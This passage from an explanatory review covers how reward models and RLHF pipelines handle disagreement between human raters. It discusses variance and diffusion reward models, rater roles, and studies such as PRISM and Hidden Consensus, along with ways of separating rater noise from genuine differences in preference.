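| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

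The published AUROC gain of 0.16 matches the rise from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The improvement is real, but both starting scores are below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. If raters were strongly divided on 15% of pairs and disagreement scores followed bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 could catch 38% of the divided pairs while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. Only a quarter of the flagged pairs would then be strongly divided.

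### Why winners alone don't reveal the spread

Suppose A has a mean score of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 92% of raters prefer A. Multiplying all four numbers by 4 gives means of 4 and 0 and standard deviations of 2. The prediction is still 92%, so no number of winner-only labels can distinguish the two descriptions.

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scaling factor can differ from prompt to prompt. A single factor for the whole dataset would do little harm, because the team could set it by convention, but when the factor varies, the team can't use the model to tell whether answers about gun control are more divisive than answers about gardening. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using preference strength, since the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale. This works only if raters mean roughly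 the same thing by "significantly better" across prompts.

Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the chances of exceeding them are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the spread and mean are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

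The mathematics works if the anchors come from the people whose disagreement the model is supposed to predict. In these experiments, the anchors came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge. Each response got only one score, so the anchors don't measure how much people differ. The estimated spread may partly reflect how hard that score was to predict.

Anchors raised RewardBench accuracy for the model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from copying a stronger model's judgments, and a fairer comparison would train an ordinary reward model on the same extra labels. On human preferences in PPE-P, at least two of the three anchored versions trained on MultiPref scored lower (56.3% and 58.2%) than the ordinary model trained on vote shares (59.3%).

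### Scores with more than one peak

A bell curve poorly describes the ratings of a response that half of raters love and half hate, because it puts the most likely score in the middle. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so the predicted distribution can peak at both ends. Training on "good", "normal" and "bad" labels ties the scale to absolute quality. But the paper's analysis shows that the pairwise loss pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. Its benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the predicted peaks match groups of raters.

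*Diffusion Reward Models* tests this more directly. A diffusion model, better known for generating images, starts with random noise and removes it in steps. Here it produces a score for a response instead of an image. Repeating the process 32 times gives 32 scores, and their distribution can have any shape.

For repeated helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the diffusion model's predicted distributions were an average of 0.80 points from the actual ones. Predicting the dataset's overall distribution for every response gave an average distance of 1.03 points. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model also had the smaller average distance, but it did slightly worse than the simple prediction on two other measures.

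Predictions had separate peaks for 63% of responses that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate peaks are therefore evidence of disagreement, but not enough to identify a particular response as divisive.

These results come from the version trained on explicit ratings. For datasets that record only which response won, the researchers gave every winner and loser artificial scores a fixed distance apart. That distance is the same whether or not the preference was nearly unanimous, so the resulting spread is harder to interpret.

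### Scores for a particular rater or group

A spread shows that people disagree but not who prefers what. A rater-conditioned model adds information about the rater, *u*, to the reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big)$$

The information about the rater can be a group label or a set of numbers learned from the rater's earlier choices. Suppose 60% of raters favour a short answer by 3 points and 40% favour a long one by 3. A single shared score gives the short answer a lead of only 0.37, while a model conditioned on the rater can learn both preferences. Conditioning also supplies the information whose absence leads to the Borda-count result, because the labels no longer depend on an unknown group.

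Group labels help only if they predict preferences. In PluriHarms, raters' personal traits explained 2–7% of the variation in harm scores, so a model conditioned on age or politics might learn little about an individual. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on personalized reward models relied on simulated disagreements whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. Simulated groups can have much clearer preferences than real ones.

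Learning from a person's own choices avoids crude categories but requires enough labels from that person. If one type of user chooses short answers 60% of the time and another 40%, each choice changes the odds between the types by a factor of only 1.5. Reaching 95% confidence about a new user's type would typically take around 40 choices. If the types chose short answers 90% and 10% of the time, two matching choices would be enough.

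### Asking, offering alternatives or abstaining

A prediction that raters will disagree is useful only if it changes what a system does. When a prompt is ambiguous, the language model can ask what the user meant or answer several interpretations. Suppose an answer to the right interpretation is worth 10 points to the user, an answer to the wrong one is worth 2, and making the user answer a question first subtracts 1 point. Asking is then better when the model is less than 87.5% sure of the interpretation. If one extra sentence could cover both interpretations, answering both would probably be better still.

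A clarifying question makes less sense when raters disagreed because some missed an error. The system should check the fact instead, since the user may not know the answer. Variance alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the system also needs evidence about the cause, such as raters' written reasons.

A reward model can abstain by leaving a pair out of training or sending it to a person. *Diffusion Reward Models* compared sampled scores for each pair and rejected the 30% of pairs whose winner was least certain. On one benchmark, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. The helpfulness figures imply that the model was right on about 64% of the pairs it rejected, so discarding them would lose some useful information.

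When a system chooses between responses, it can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each response's score. Ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved the diffusion model's selections, but by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. The penalty also favours inoffensive answers. If 60% of people give a response 5 out of 5 and 40% give it 1, its mean is 3.4 and its penalized score is about 2.6. A response that everyone rates 3 would rank above it, although most people prefer the first.

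## Which disagreements should be kept?

Whether to keep a disagreement depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to record a developer's policy, a rater who departs from that policy has made a mistake, but if they are meant to record what the public wants, that rater's label is part of the result. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this purpose explicit. He distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority.

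Suppose a user asks when Malaysia became independent. One response gives 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent. The other gives 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Seven of ten raters prefer 1957 and three prefer 1963.

| Role | Question for raters | Who should answer | What to do with the 7–3 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Which date fits our guideline? | People who judge as the developer would | Take the majority, or let the developer decide |
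| Evidence about a fact | Which response is more accurate? | Historians | Take the majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | Which date would Malaysians accept? | A cross-section of Malaysians | Record 70% and 30% |
| Authority | Which date should the assistant give? | A random or representative sample of Malaysians | Follow a voting rule chosen in advance |

InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened for raters who agreed with them. A developer in this position can overrule the three raters or all ten.

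Evidence can change a developer's mind about whether to keep a disagreement. If raters split over which of two dates is correct, historians might point out that each date is right for a different event, so the raters disagreed about how to read the question. When the labels are meant to measure public opinion, a low agreement rate may be accurate, and removing raters who often disagree would distort the measurement.

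Giving raters authority goes further, because the developer accepts their decision even when the developer still disagrees. Coyne compares this to a government creating an independent agency. He says the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must consent to their authority. Few preference datasets come close to meeting either condition. Majority rule is also easier to defend when people who lose one vote can win others, but residents of Sabah and Sarawak, for example, might lose every vote on national history.

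Some of the roles raters can play conflict with each other. A developer can't claim that its raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a claim could appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto raters when the developer still made the important decisions. Raters can more easily provide both evidence and authority, as jurors do. A jury's verdict carries weight both because it tends to be right and because of how its members were chosen.

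Coyne recommends having different people judge different qualities. The developer could decide the assistant's tone, experts could check a medication dose, a cross-section of the public could judge offensiveness, and a representative panel could decide how to handle political controversies. Coyne does not say who should decide what happens when these qualities conflict.

### The case for one standard

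A developer needs to know how its model will behave. If an assistant answers the same question with 1957 for one user and 1963 for another, testers can't tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Coyne adds that what a model says affects its company's reputation, and that it is clearer who is responsible for harm when the developer makes the decisions.

Conflicting labels may also come from unclear instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by community standards or in her own opinion. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may partly explain low agreement, though he doesn't test it. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) argues that methods that learn from disagreement typically take the labelling scheme as given, without testing whether its criteria are vague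 or its categories overlap. A model trained to preserve disagreement caused by these flaws would partly be learning the flaws themselves.

A single standard can include both dates. A guideline could require the assistant to say that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963. Most of the ten raters would probably accept that answer, and the model would be just as predictable as if the guideline required one date. This only works when the two views are compatible, which they aren't if raters disagree about whether the assistant should answer a question or refuse.

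### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Choosing one winner can discard answers that most raters would have accepted. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three randomly assigned participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the three answers, including none.

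On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. For one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and workplace norms. A dataset that records only the winner would not distinguish that second answer from one that nobody accepted.

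But the 79% is weak evidence of pluralism. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. About 20 prompts would have had two or more responses that everyone accepted, and the actual number was 23.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner distorts how popular each response looks. Response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although each had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. But on 44 prompts, responses tied for first. If ties went to the response listed first, random ratings would give A, B and C about 56, 31 and 19 wins, so A's lead may come largely from tie-breaking.

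The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some people accepted a losing response for something specific in it. The paper gives four such cases as illustrations. Having coders sort all the reasons, without knowing which response won, would show how typical these four cases are.

### What PRISM found about different people

The result of a majority vote also depends on who votes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider.

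The ranking of models changed with the group of people rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this could be chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Some could also be due to topic, since different groups raised different topics and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. But participants still differed on near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

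Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white participants tended to choose models that scored slightly higher on average across the whole population than those chosen by a representative panel of 100. But non-white participants were worse off under the all-white panel, which a developer who tracked only the average score would have missed.

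In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three randomly chosen others. This could happen even if everyone wanted the same things. Under the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options, a model that everyone scored 0.9 points above three equal rivals would also be chosen 45% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that slider scores contain noise from individual raters, and the inconsistent repeat scores described earlier came from this dataset.

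### How the choice of raters changes a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters differed by at least one point on a five-point scale for about 85% of responses.

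Some ratings differed by demographic group. The paper reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 to 0.44).

The team used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The choice of raters had a small but measurable effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

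The way the team combined conflicting ratings had a larger one:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging also removes disagreement, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because each response had only about three raters. Three raters can each give a different rating on a five-point scale, and the team broke ties at random, which would also explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the responses, so models trained on those alone had far less data.

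A model can become less toxic without representing raters more fairly. For example, a developer could probably reduce toxicity further by training only on the strictest raters' labels, which would leave out everyone else's views. The experiment supports using information from all the raters, but it doesn't show that the resulting model reflects their different views.

### Telling noise from real differences

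Kraus and Kroll want to preserve disagreement on subjective tasks, but they accept that some of this disagreement is noise. Someone who wants a single standard can argue that all of it may be noise. Three kinds of evidence can help separate noise from real differences in a particular dataset.

**Repeat labels** show how much raters waver. The earlier formula linking agreement between raters (*A*) to their average self-consistency (*S*) also splits the disagreement rate into two parts:

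$$1 - A = \underbrace{(1-S)}_{\text{wavering}} + \underbrace{(S-A)}_{\text{stable differences}}$$

If raters agree with each other on 65% of pairs and repeat their own choices on 80%, then 20 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement come from raters changing their own choices, and 15 come from stable differences between raters. The earlier cautions about memory and changed instructions still apply. Repeating about 400 pairs would be enough to estimate self-consistency to within roughly four percentage points.

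Few researchers collect this evidence. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language technology, report a repeat test. One practitioner interviewed for the paper called the test "low-hanging fruit".

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective 250 texts were, and no two raters' scores correlated above 0.24. When two of them later scored the same texts again, their scores correlated at 0.68. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. This doesn't mean the raters had improved, because unusually large gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt anyway. But keeping the original scores as a record of two different perspectives would have preserved a lot of noise.

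Stated reasons help explain disagreements that persist. Two raters may both pick 1963, one because Sabah and Sarawak joined that year and the other because they think Malaya was still a colony until then. Raters should write their reasons before they see anyone else's vote. Some will still invent a reason for a choice they made carelessly, so reasons work best alongside repeat labels.

**Stable group differences** show that votes reflect something about the raters. If people from Sabah and Sarawak favour 1963 more often than people from the peninsula, the difference should reappear with new raters and on related questions, and it should be larger than the difference between randomly formed groups. If groups don't differ, that doesn't prove the votes are noise, because individuals within a group can hold firm but different views. A group difference could also come from what people learned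 at school rather than what they value.

Together, these sources of evidence suggest different treatments for the same 7–3 vote:

| What the team finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters often switch dates on a repeat | No firm preference | Treat the responses as close |
| Choices are stable, but raters give two meanings of "independent" | Ambiguous question | Clarify it and collect new labels, or accept an answer that covers both |
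| Choices are stable, but some reasons contain a factual error | Missing knowledge | Correct the error and ask again |
| Choices are stable, and raters understand both dates but want different emphasis | Diverging preferences | Keep the votes, with information about who cast them |

Even in the last case, a developer that uses raters only to extend its own judgment can choose one date. It should then describe the result as company policy rather than as what Malaysians prefer.

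### When the evidence is missing

Many existing datasets contain one vote per rater on each pair, with no reasons and little information about the raters. A team can't tell from these votes alone why raters disagreed, so it shouldn't call the disagreements evidence of either pluralism or noise. If it can still reach the raters, asking them to judge a small number of the pairs again and write down their reasons would be a better use of money than collecting another large batch of single votes.

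How to handle a disagreement depends partly on what the labels are for. A developer can settle questions about its own policy, and a specialist can check disputed facts. If the labels are meant to measure public opinion, it is safer to keep the vote shares than to use a majority label, which would hide a 7–3 split.

The team should also keep every original vote with an anonymous rater ID, even if it trains on a combined label. It can then combine the votes again later under a different rule. If it deleted the three votes for 1963, it would have to hire new raters to find out whether those votes reflected a real disagreement.
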